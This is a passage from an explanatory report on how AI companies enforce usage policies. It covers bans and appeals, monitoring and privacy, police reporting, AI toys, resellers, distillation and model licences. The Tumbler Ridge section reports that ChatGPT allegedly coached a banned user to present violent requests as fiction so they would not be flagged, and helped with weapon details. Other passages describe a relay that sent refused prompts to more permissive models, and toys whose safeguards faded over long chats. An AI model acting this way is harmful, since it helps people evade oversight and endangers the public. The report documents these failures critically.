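Identity documents are also hard to replace, and a user can't change her face or date of birth as she would a stolen password. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers who had breached one of its contractors might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Some of those users had sent the photos to prove their age. OpenAI has also asked for government identity documents from organisations that want to use some of its models through the API.

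The safety identifiers that OpenAI recommends to deployers reveal less, because the clinic sends a code in place of a patient's name. But if the clinic makes the code simply by hashing an email address, anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match. The clinic can prevent this by adding a secret value to the address before hashing, which still lets it match codes to patients without letting OpenAI do so.

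For most users, a code like this seems a better trade-off than a passport check. It lets the provider link one person's requests and block them if necessary, which is most of what abuse monitoring requires. A real name helps when the provider has to judge whether someone is qualified to do dangerous work, such as running tests on a power grid.

### Services that no provider can read

OpenAI is testing a stronger form of privacy, called Private Inference. Chief executive Sam Altman announced on 25 November that a small group of customers had begun using it, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). It relies on *confidential computing*, in which a processor handles data inside a sealed area that the machine's operator can't see into. Before sending anything, the customer's software can request proof from the hardware of which program is running there, a check known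 as *remote attestation*. Apple, Google and Meta already run services of this kind.

Supporters of this approach want protection that doesn't depend on a company keeping its word. With ordinary zero retention, OpenAI could in principle read a prompt while processing it, and the customer has to trust its promise not to. A sealed system should protect the prompt even from a dishonest employee or an intruder with an administrator's password. It would also leave the provider with nothing readable to give a court.

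Monitoring could continue even if the model runs in a sealed area. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues that safety and privacy are less opposed than people assume (Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*). A classifier could run next to the model, inside the sealed area, and send out only a short alert. The customer could confirm that this was the program running, which would address the worry about what the scanning software does with decrypted text.

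But *Private AI Clouds Are the Future of Inference* points out that users would still have to trust the hardware manufacturer and the monitoring system. An alert marked "biology, severe" reveals something about a patient even if it leaves out her words, and a more detailed alert would reveal more. Attestation proves which program is running, but somebody competent still has to check whether that program is safe.

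Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. If a sealed classifier blocks a researcher by mistake, nobody at the provider can read the conversation unless she shares it. When criminals find a new way past the filters, the provider will want to change the classifier within hours, but a cautious customer will want to inspect each new version before trusting it with patients' data.

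Retention has its clearest advantage in investigating incidents. The attacker mentioned earlier, who used a stolen API key, worked for about three weeks. An investigator who discovered the theft on the last day could use 30 days of records to read everything the attacker had done, then search other accounts for the same methods. With zero retention or a sealed service that stores nothing, the investigator would have only the alerts raised at the time, and no alerts at all if the classifiers had missed the attack.

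The companies have published little about how often this advantage matters. Anthropic reports substantial evidence of attempted misuse, some of it involving stolen credentials, but doesn't say in its announcements how many attacks it caught only because it had kept the traffic. It also doesn't argue for keeping traffic for 30 days rather than 10 or 60. Businesses that objected to the policy had to weigh a definite loss of privacy for their clients against a benefit they couldn't measure.

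Large businesses now have a reasonable compromise, because their records are still kept in case of an investigation and their own staff decide who reads them. People on ordinary consumer plans for ChatGPT or Claude can't choose either new system, though they may share more private information with a chatbot than a bank does.

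## How often are the rules enforced, and how accurately?

Twice a year, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it has banned, appeals it has received, and bans it has reversed. It banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 and fewer in the first half of 2025. The number roughly doubled in the second half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months.

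| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

The reports don't explain the jump. Claude may have gained users, Anthropic may have become better at finding breaches, or someone may have created fake accounts in bulk. The company may also have changed what it counts. Its reports for 2024 and early 2025 mentioned only breaches of the usage policy. Since January 2026 they have also mentioned breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on where people may use Claude. The change could just be clearer wording, but if Anthropic wasn't counting bans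 for these other breaches before, the later figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

### Why few reversals don't mean few mistakes

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed 42,000 of 11.4 million bans, or about 0.4%. Most banned users never appealed, so the share of mistaken bans could be higher.

Suppose 57,000 of the bans were mistakes, all of those users appealed, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 of the mistaken bans. Its error rate would be 0.5%. Now suppose 570,000 bans were mistakes but only a tenth of those users appealed. Anthropic would again receive 57,000 justified appeals and reverse 42,000 bans. Its published figures would be the same, but its error rate would be 5%.

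The people who appeal aren't a random sample of those banned. A spammer with 500 accounts will probably open another instead of writing to complain. Someone who used a free account once a month may switch to a different chatbot. The people most likely to appeal are those who depended on the account, and they could be right or wrong about the ban.

The rise in successful appeals, from 3.3% to 10.6%, is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. A low rate would not show that the bans were accurate, because a company could keep the rate low by rejecting valid appeals.

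Appealing can also be difficult. Banned users must log in to the banned account to reach the form, and Anthropic warns on its help page that replies are taking longer than normal. *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案* (ASI 启示录, 2026) recounts complaints from developers who lost their accounts. One had paid for Claude's Max plan and lost access on 3 October without warning. Anthropic rejected the appeal because of a breach of its usage policy but didn't say which rule, and it called its second refusal final. Another user complained of being banned 15 minutes after signing up, before sending a message.

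These accounts give only the users' side. Anthropic might have had good evidence against both users, and the second ban could have followed from something at sign-up, such as a stolen card. But users who don't know which rule they allegedly broke can't easily defend themselves. If the company told the administrator who scanned her own network that it had banned her for unauthorised scanning, she could send proof that her employer owned the machines.

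A mistake about an organisation can affect many people at once. In April 2026, Anthropic wrongly suspended some 60 Claude accounts at the company Belo. Even if Anthropic counted all of them as bans, they would make up only about one in 190,000 of its bans for that half-year, too few to notice in the totals. According to its current help page, when Anthropic puts an organisation on hold for "unusual activity", members whose own accounts are in good standing can see which organisation is on hold and request a review.

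### Why bans don't measure compliance

The ban figures also can't show how many people follow the rules. That would require at least the total number of accounts, which Anthropic's reports don't include. The accounts it banned in the first half of 2026 would be about 11% of the total if there were 100 million accounts, but about 2% if there were 500 million.

Measuring how often the usage policy is enforced would also require the reasons for the bans. Anthropic's help page lists as reasons repeated breaches of the usage policy, creating an account from an unsupported location, and breaches of the terms of service. The total may therefore count a ban for signing up from a country where Claude isn't available the same as a ban for using Claude to write ransomware.

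One person or company can also be behind many bans. In a report on attempts to distil its models, Anthropic describes networks that resell access to Claude through fraudulent accounts and replace each account the company bans. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts. If Anthropic banned all of them every week and the network replaced them, that would add about 520,000 bans in six months.

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it disclosed that customers who broke its rules had brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). This figure is more useful than the ban totals because it gives some idea of scale. But it covers only customers whose access Anthropic later limited or ended, so it leaves out any it hasn't caught. It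 also measures revenue, not harm. A large reseller could account for much of it, while someone planning violence on a free account would add nothing.

After expanding its detection systems in August and September, Anthropic also warned investors in the filing that stricter enforcement could slow its growth. It therefore has a financial reason to be lenient with customers who spend a lot, but it also has a reason to prevent serious misuse, which could bring lawsuits and bad publicity.

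### Child-safety reports and threat reports

The figures on child sexual abuse material are easier to interpret because Anthropic publishes how it found most of the material. In the first half of 2026, it made 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American organisation that receives such reports. About 84% came from matching files against known images, which is unlikely to produce false alarms. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for uncatalogued images, and 193 concerned other harm, such as grooming.

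A year earlier, Anthropic had reported 613 pieces of content, and the only detection method it described was matching known images. Some of the increase probably reflects better detection rather than more abuse. OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, more than eight times as many as Anthropic. OpenAI has far more users, so this doesn't show that its users are more likely to break the rule. OpenAI's transparency page gives no totals for bans or appeals to compare with Anthropic's.

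Both companies also publish threat reports, which describe particular investigations. OpenAI (2025) reported disrupting more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, about two a month. Their activities included scams, hacking and covert political campaigns. The reports are good evidence that providers catch some sophisticated groups, but not of how many they miss.

The groups that providers catch may also be unusually careless. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports, which revealed how the operators tried to avoid exposure. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign that ran a fake research centre in Latin America. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* explains that the campaign's operators also used ChatGPT for their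 internal reports. They asked the model to find events they could take credit for. A group that kept its internal reports off ChatGPT would have given investigators much less evidence.

In the same report, OpenAI described an Iranian campaign that placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under invented journalists' names. The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, so if the operators used ChatGPT from the start, OpenAI took more than a year to stop them. The company didn't disclose how many accounts it banned in either case. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) also acknowledges that such activity is seldom limited to one platform, so a provider sees only part of it.

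In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases of research that could support biological weapons. It banned the scientists involved but couldn't "assert that they intended harm", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. It is hard to say whether such bans are accurate, because that depends on their purpose. Some may be mistakes if the purpose is to punish people with bad intentions, but all may be correct if it is to keep dangerous help away from anyone the company can't vouch for.

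One of those bans didn't last. The user had reached Claude through an intermediary platform that got around Anthropic's regional restrictions and sent any prompt Claude refused to more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator came back with new identities, as Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, reports. (The next section covers what providers can do about intermediaries.)

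### The Tumbler Ridge attack

A provider can ban the right person and still fail to prevent harm. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account more than seven months earlier.

OpenAI described that decision in a letter to the Canadian government. Its automated system flagged the account in June 2025, and people then reviewed it to check for breaches of the usage policy and decide whether to tell the police. About a dozen employees looked at the posts, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026). Employees discussed alerting the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Logic, but the company decided the messages didn't meet its threshold. It closed the account and told nobody outside the company.

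The attacker then opened a second account, which OpenAI's systems for keeping out banned users missed. The company found it only after police released the attacker's name. In September 2026, the magazine Mother Jones published what it said were extracts from the attacker's chats. According to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, the magazine reported that OpenAI had banned the first account over talk of attacking a famous mall. On the second account, ChatGPT reportedly advised the attacker to present violent situations as fictional to avoid being flagged again. The magazine also quoted ChatGPT describing what a shotgun would do in a crowded classroom. According to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026), a second article, in November, reported that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device the attacker had made with a 3D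 printer and suggested improvements. OpenAI had not responded to requests for comment when the news reports appeared.

If these accounts are right, OpenAI's detection and review worked well enough in June 2025 to identify a dangerous user, but the ban left her free to start again on an account with no history. The model's safeguards also failed, because a well-trained model should have refused to help anyone avoid detection, whether or not the company knew who was asking.

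### When should a provider tell the police?

At the time of the ban, OpenAI reported users to the police if it found "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. Later in February 2026, it told Canadian officials that it had made the test more flexible. It can now report someone who hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack if there may still be a risk of imminent violence. Experts in mental health and behaviour help assess difficult cases. In a letter quoted by The Logic, OpenAI acknowledged that it would have reported the June account under the new rules.

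According to Global News, OpenAI said it had begun improving its criteria "several months ago", which would be before the attack. It had apparently not rechecked the June account against the new criteria. After the attack, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that OpenAI would review old cases and report any that met the new standard. *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the company didn't confirm this when BetaKit asked. By September, the minister's office was saying that OpenAI had reviewed past cases.

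The argument for a lower reporting threshold is that people planning violence don't necessarily tell a chatbot when and where they will act, so a provider that waits for all the details may never get them. A ban also doesn't protect anyone outside the service, whereas the police can speak to the person, learn whether she has guns, and check what other agencies know about her. Van Dort argues for a legal framework for reporting serious online threats, so that companies don't each have to decide what to do.

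The argument against reporting more users to the police is that most people who write about violence will never commit any. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider would report 100 people a year under a strict threshold, 5 of whom are planning an attack, and 2,000 under a looser one, 8 of whom are. The looser threshold would give the police a chance to stop three more attackers, but they would also investigate nearly 1,900 more people who had planned nothing. Some would be novelists, and others would be in a mental health crisis, when a visit from armed officers can be dangerous. People who feared such a visit might also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, including people it could have persuaded to get help.

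Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, opposes a broader duty to report because it could weaken privacy and encourage companies to watch their users more closely. Geist would rather have governments require clear, consistent safety policies that the public can read.

Tumbler Ridge supports a modest change better than a sweeping one. A dozen people had read the attacker's messages and found them bad enough to close the account. A provider could lower its threshold for reporting to the police only for users whom human reviewers have already banned over violence. This would add far fewer reports than sending the police everything a classifier flags. The provider could also publish how many people it reports and how often the police find a real threat. OpenAI's transparency page gives the number of requests the company receives from governments, but not the number of reports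 it makes to the police about planned violence.

In February, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI about its policies and its exchanges with the Tumbler Ridge attacker, and in September ordered it to produce the information. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). A federal bill, C-34, would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and to have crisis procedures for cases involving violence. It was not yet law in late September, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026).

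### Do products refuse what their policies forbid?

Outsiders can test whether a provider's products do what its policy prohibits, though they can't inspect its bans. In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) tested *custom GPTs*, versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions and publish in OpenAI's store. Their program sent each GPT requests designed to draw out forbidden behaviour, and a language model judged the answers against OpenAI's policy. Of 782 GPTs, 58.7% showed signs of breaking the policy.

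The sample covered only romantic, cybersecurity and academic GPTs, so the rate for the whole store could be quite different. More importantly, most of the problems came from OpenAI's underlying model rather than from the instructions people had added, so removing every offending GPT would have left much the same problem in ordinary ChatGPT.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran a similar test on political content for *Fake Image Factories* (2024). It tried 40 prompts about that year's American election on each of four image generators, including ChatGPT Plus and Midjourney. The tools produced misleading election images in 41% of the 160 tests, and Midjourney produced them in 65% of its tests. All of the prompts asked for something deceptive, so these rates don't show how often ordinary users get such images. Both studies also predate the current models, which may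 do better or worse.

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, failed publicly and on a much larger scale in late December 2025 and January 2026. Users of the social network X asked it to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis or less, and Grok posted the results. The same campaign group estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

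xAI's policy already forbade users to depict real people pornographically. Musk responded to the criticism by warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. That comparison overlooks what the product did. Someone who uploads an abusive picture already has it, while a user of Grok typed a sentence and xAI's model made the picture. At roughly 270,000 images a day, the company also had no realistic prospect of dealing with the users one at a time.

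xAI could have prevented most of this without knowing anyone's intentions. A rule that depends on consent is hard to enforce, as it is for other intimate images, but a company can refuse to let strangers undress people in photographs at all. In mid-January, X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. To the extent that this built-in safeguard worked, it protected women even from users who knew the policy and didn't care.

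### What outsiders can find out

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores AI developers on how much they disclose. Klyman noted in 2024 that all ten developers in the 2023 edition published their rules, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them.

The average openness score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in the 2025 edition. How people use the models after release, and with what effects, was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. The editions don't use the same indicators or cover the same companies, so the lower average doesn't show that fewer developers now explain their enforcement. Anthropic's twice-yearly counts are more than most developers offered in 2023, though they leave the main questions unanswered.

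Anthropic could estimate how many of its bans are mistaken fairly cheaply by having independent reviewers examine 1,000 chosen at random, whether or not the users had appealed. If the reviewers found 20 mistakes, the true error rate would probably be between about 1% and 3%. Across 11.4 million bans, that would be roughly 114,000 to 342,000 accounts closed by mistake. The reviewers would have to read some private conversations, but only a tiny fraction of them. They would also need to publish results separately for each type of rule, because a ban for paying with a stolen card is much easier to get right than one for unauthorised hacking.

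Outside researchers are the obvious people to look for the opposite error, breaches that providers miss, but usage policies discourage them. Rodriguez and colleagues had to send hundreds of GPTs the kind of request that OpenAI forbids. OpenAI currently bans "unsolicited safety testing", so anyone who repeated the study without permission would risk losing an account, perhaps the one they use for the rest of their work. Researchers who test anyway may avoid the companies quickest to ban people, so the models with the strictest enforcement could be the least tested.

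*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two protections for researchers who test a company's models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under the legal protection, the company would promise not to sue them. Under the technical one, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts for this research. The technical protection matters more day to day, because a classifier can close an account long before any lawyer learns of the research.

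The obvious difficulty with a safe harbour for researchers is that an attacker can claim to be one. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting independent bodies, such as universities, vet researchers in advance, or giving those who lose access a transparent appeal. Independent vetting would also stop the company from choosing only friendly critics. The company could keep its filters on, and researchers could report which ones failed without being banned for testing them.

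## Who enforces the rules when other companies build on or resell the model?

Tracing a breach is harder when the company that wrote the rules doesn't hold the customer's account. If the clinic reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock, for example, Anthropic writes the rules, Amazon runs the cloud service, and only the clinic knows what its app does with the answers.

### One rule, from Anthropic to the patient

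Anthropic's usage policy requires a qualified person to review personal medical advice before a patient receives it. The policy covers customers who use Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers, as well as direct customers. If a clinic uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon also makes the policy part of its own contract with the clinic. According to ConductAtlas' *Layered Model Provider Acceptable Use Policy*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' terms, Bedrock customers must comply with the terms of every outside model they use. ConductAtlas worked from an incomplete copy, so Amazon's exact wording may differ. A developer can change its policy without Amazon changing anything, so the clinic could acquire a new duty without hearing from Amazon.

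Similarly, a company that signs up for the API directly with OpenAI accepts the usage policies under OpenAI's *Business Terms*. Copies of those policies can go out of date. The documentation of Databricks, a data and AI company, includes a copy of the OpenAI policy that took effect in October 2025, which lacks the rules added in November 2026.

The contracts bind the clinic to the review rule, but they don't give Amazon or Anthropic information about whether the clinic complies. Amazon's computers receive a patient's question and return an answer. Any review by a clinician happens after the answer has left Amazon's system, so the traffic looks the same whether or not the clinician reviews it. Anthropic has even less information, because any retained text stays with Amazon. The patient sees only the final message and may not know that the rule exists. Anthropic would probably learn of a breach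 only if somebody complained.

The chain of contracts is weakest for rules about what the deployer does outside the conversation. A request for malware is easier to police, because whoever runs the model can see it.

### From application review to monitoring

OpenAI used to ask companies what they were building, and its change log shows how closely it controlled their applications. In February 2021 it clarified that it did not permit tools for generating tweets or Instagram posts. That November it revised its lists of disallowed uses and uses it would almost always approve. In March 2022 it reorganised the whole policy document around "App Review", and in June it sorted applications into categories, each with its own requirements.

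OpenAI stopped requiring prior approval and registration in late 2022 and relied on monitoring instead. The October 2022 entry describes an "outcomes-based approach", which presumably meant judging applications by what they did rather than what their makers planned.

A reviewer can stop a bad product before anyone uses it, and can ask about things the traffic may never reveal, such as the age of the users. But applicants can lie, or change the product once they have approval. Review is also expensive. If 100,000 companies applied in a year and each application took two hours, OpenAI would need about 110 full-time reviewers, and every harmless application would have to wait its turn. (These numbers are invented.)

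Monitoring doesn't delay developers, and it covers what a product actually does, including things its maker didn't intend. However, it starts only once people are using the product, and it can detect a breach only if the breach is visible in the requests and answers.

### FoloToy's teddy bear

FoloToy, a company in Singapore, sold a $99 talking teddy bear called Kumma. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but owners could choose a different model through a web portal. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested Kumma and three other AI toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report from the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. They bought the toys, so they didn't need an account that OpenAI could close.

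The toy Kumma discussed sexual topics at length and introduced ideas the researchers had not raised, according to AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*. When the researchers mentioned "kink", it explained the subject in detail and asked about their preferences. It also gave advice on where to find knives, pills and matches. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reports that those answers came from tests with a model made by Mistral. If so, OpenAI could address only some of the toy's problems.

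OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days of the publication of PIRG's report on 13 November 2025. In Fox Business's *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, OpenAI said that its rules apply to every developer using its API and that "we monitor and enforce them". But NPR (2025) noted that the suspension came only after PIRG had reported the problem. OpenAI doesn't appear to have found it first. One possible reason is that the same conversation might be acceptable with an adult. It was a breach because the product was for children, which the conversation itself need not have revealed.

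FoloToy's chief executive told CNN on 19 November that the company had withdrawn its AI toys and begun an internal audit (Bacon, 2025, *AI-powered children's toys are here, but are they safe?*). Its Kumma toy was back on sale by the end of the month, after what the company called a "full week of rigorous review". PIRG said that FoloToy had changed the toy after the audit (The National, 2025).

It was hard to tell which model the toy used when it returned to sale. AFP found that FoloToy's website named Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, while Gizmodo found that it named GPT-4o. Landymore found GPT-5.1 among the choices in the toy's portal. Some news outlets inferred that OpenAI had lifted the suspension. But Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI told PIRG in 2026 that FoloToy's access was still revoked, even though the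 toymaker was still advertising GPT-5.1. Landymore suggests that FoloToy may have lied, opened an account under another name, or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models. It could also have bought access through another company.

Suspending FoloToy therefore may not have kept OpenAI's models out of the toy, and parents had no way to check. The publicity may have changed the toy more than the suspension did, but the two happened too close together to tell their effects apart.

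### Would a review have caught it?

If OpenAI had asked FoloToy who would use its product, it might have learned that the company was making a toy. PIRG later tried signing up as a developer with five companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions", Landymore reports, while Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then used three of the platforms to build chatbots that imitated an AI teddy bear, each in under 15 minutes.

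The companies' rules on children's products also differ. Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use Gemini. OpenAI bars children under 13 from ChatGPT but lets toymakers build on its models and makes them responsible for keeping children safe.

A reviewer who tried each toy for ten minutes would probably still have approved two that produced sexually explicit answers in longer conversations. Both were among seven more toys in tests that PIRG published in November 2026, described in KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*. The two toys, marketed for children as young as three, began by treating the user as a child but lost track of this as the conversation went on. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes and the GoLabs AI Panda's after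 30 to 40. The researchers had to question the toys persistently, so the tests don't show how often a child would hear such answers.

R.J. Cross of PIRG would at least want AI companies to know which customers say they are making products for children. That seems a sensible minimum. It would take far less work than reviewing every application, and it would improve monitoring, because a classifier could flag a conversation about sex as a breach if the request were labelled as coming from a toy. A toymaker could lie, but toys are advertised publicly, so the provider could often check.

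Shops have begun to require the kind of approval that OpenAI dropped. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed listings for the toys PIRG had flagged, and Amazon will require approval before anyone sells an AI toy on its site, according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons*. A shop has far fewer AI toys to check than OpenAI has applications, and it can stop a sale whichever model the toy uses. New York and California have gone further, enacting five-year and four-year bans respectively on toys with AI chatbots.

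### Companies that pass on access

PIRG could at least buy and test FoloToy's product. An *intermediary*, which resells or passes on access to another company's model, may have thousands of customers doing unrelated things, and the developer may see only one account. Closing that account would cut off everyone who uses it, so the developer can block a single user only if the intermediary forwards end-user identifiers.

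Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has again required prior review and approval for any service that lets others directly access its models, such as a website selling access to 20 developers' models through one API. A company that only uses a model to power features of its own application, such as the clinic's symptom app, is exempt. An app with a general chat box and a menu of models is harder to classify.

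OpenAI doesn't explain the change in its summary of the update, and the policy doesn't list what OpenAI looks for in an applicant. But reviewing intermediaries makes more sense than reviewing every application built on the model, because there are fewer intermediaries and one careless intermediary can let in many users whom the developer has already banned.

Anthropic forbids anyone to resell or proxy Claude "through unauthorized means". This includes services that send other people's requests through a consumer subscription or disguise which product is making the request. Customers also may not let anyone Anthropic has banned use Claude, or help people use it from unsupported regions. One of the scientists Anthropic banned in September had got around its regional restrictions in this way.

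Rules like these work best on businesses that want to stay on good terms with the developer. Criminals won't apply for approval. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes how some sell tools that run on stolen API keys, so that the keys' owners pay for the attacks. The developer has to rely on detecting stolen keys and fraudulent accounts to counter these sellers.

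Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency linked the lower cost of attacks to the spread of automated hacking tools used with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). This supports the companies' concern about resale but doesn't show how many attackers used resold access and how many downloaded a model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* cites a count of 10,848 services running such tools but doesn't break them down by model. If most attackers use downloaded models, stricter rules on resale will do little to stop them.

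### Training rival models

Resold access is also useful to companies that want to distil a model, which OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid.

OpenAI's November policy bars customers from using its models to write training data or exercises for a model intended as a substitute for OpenAI's, to score a rival model's answers for training, or to choose which data to train on. The ban also covers people who train nothing themselves. For example, a contractor paid to rank 50,000 chatbot answers from best to worst would break the rule by having GPT do it and selling the rankings to a company training a competing model. Customers may still use OpenAI's models to test and compare models, provided nobody later uses the results for forbidden training. A customer's contract can also allow exceptions.

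OpenAI's safety argument is that distillation can copy a model's capabilities without its safeguards. For example, someone could collect thousands of good answers about computer security, delete any refusals, and train a new model on the rest. The new model might learn much of the skill, but it would not have OpenAI's filters, account bans and monitoring.

The ban also protects OpenAI from competition, and its wording targets competing models more than dangerous ones. A rival that distilled OpenAI's model and gave the result excellent safeguards would break the rule. A company that used the same answers to train an unguarded model for some narrow purpose might not, if that model was no substitute for OpenAI's, though other rules could still apply. A rule written only for safety would depend on the new model's safeguards. The safety argument is reasonable for the most dangerous capabilities,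 but it doesn't justify a ban this broad.

The dispute is now between governments. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters.

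Distillation is common, as its defenders say, and it is not in itself illegal. But a lab that used fraudulent accounts to obtain a model's answers would have broken the developer's terms, however ordinary its training method was. The terms are less help against a lab that buys a ready-made collection of answers from a middleman, because that lab may never have agreed to the terms.

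## What can a usage policy do once the model can be downloaded?

OpenAI could suspend FoloToy because the teddy bear's conversations ran through OpenAI's computers. If FoloToy had instead downloaded gpt-oss and run it on a rented server, OpenAI would have had no logs, no account to close, and no way to update or recall the copy. Its only hold over FoloToy would have been the licence, which sets the conditions for copying and using the model.

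Once a model has been downloaded, a usage policy can bind people only if the developer has made it part of the licence, and many haven't.

### Which licences restrict use

A *permissive* licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, lets anyone use, change and pass on a model for any purpose, as long as they keep the licence text and copyright notices with it. Programmers wrote these licences for ordinary software. The standard definition of open source rules out bans on particular fields of use, so a company that wants to forbid weapons work has to write its own licence or use a different kind.

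Developers often change licences between versions, so the table gives a year for each release.

| Release | Licence | Does the licence forbid particular purposes? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | Meta's own | Yes, through a usage policy that is part of it |
| Gemma 2 (2024) | Google's own | Yes, through a prohibited-use policy |
| DeepSeek V2 and V3 (2024) | DeepSeek's own | Yes, in an attachment |
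| Mistral 7B v0.3 (2024) | Apache 2.0 | No |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B (2024) | Apache 2.0 | No |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Apache 2.0 | No |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | MIT with one added condition | No |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Moonshot's own | No, but it limits resale by large hosting companies |

Most of the 2024 entries come from *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a research paper that lists the terms of every model it used. The DeepSeek entry comes from *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025).

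Some developers publish a usage policy next to a permissive licence, which leaves users with contradictory instructions. Alibaba has one for Qwen, but neither the licence nor the model cards mention it, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. Someone could break that policy while keeping to the Apache licence, which already grants broad rights without conditions on use. OpenAI's separate policy for gpt-oss asks for little more than obeying the law, so it creates less of a conflict. (Whether courts would enforce any of these terms is a question for the next section.)

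Model cards can contradict licences in the same way. Klyman's *Foundation Models Without Acceptable Use Policies* notes that the card for GPT-NeoX 20B, an older model from the research group EleutherAI, warns against using it for human-facing interactions without supervision. The model is released under the Apache 2.0 licence, so a clinic that ignored the warning and let the model talk to patients unsupervised would still be complying with the licence.

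Moonshot, a Chinese developer, licenses its Kimi models on commercial conditions, which Willison (2026) quotes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Under the K2 licence, a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name. Under the K3 licence, a company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over 12 months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. A criminal who runs K3 on his own machines breaks neither condition.

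Licences that restrict use spread quickly at first. In late September 2022, 0.54% of the model repositories on Hugging Face used an OpenRAIL licence, an early type with use restrictions, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) put the share for all such licences at over 20% around the end of 2023. The trend since then is less clear. In 2025 McDuff and colleagues found use restrictions on 12.1% of nearly 650,000 licensed models, while *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) put a similar category at 19.0% that April. The two 2025 studies sorted licences differently, so the share may have fallen a lot or hardly at all.

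Among the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026, 21.2% had a usage policy and 61.4% had a permissive licence. The rapid growth seems to have ended, and the three newest releases in the table let users choose what to use them for.

### How a Responsible AI Licence works

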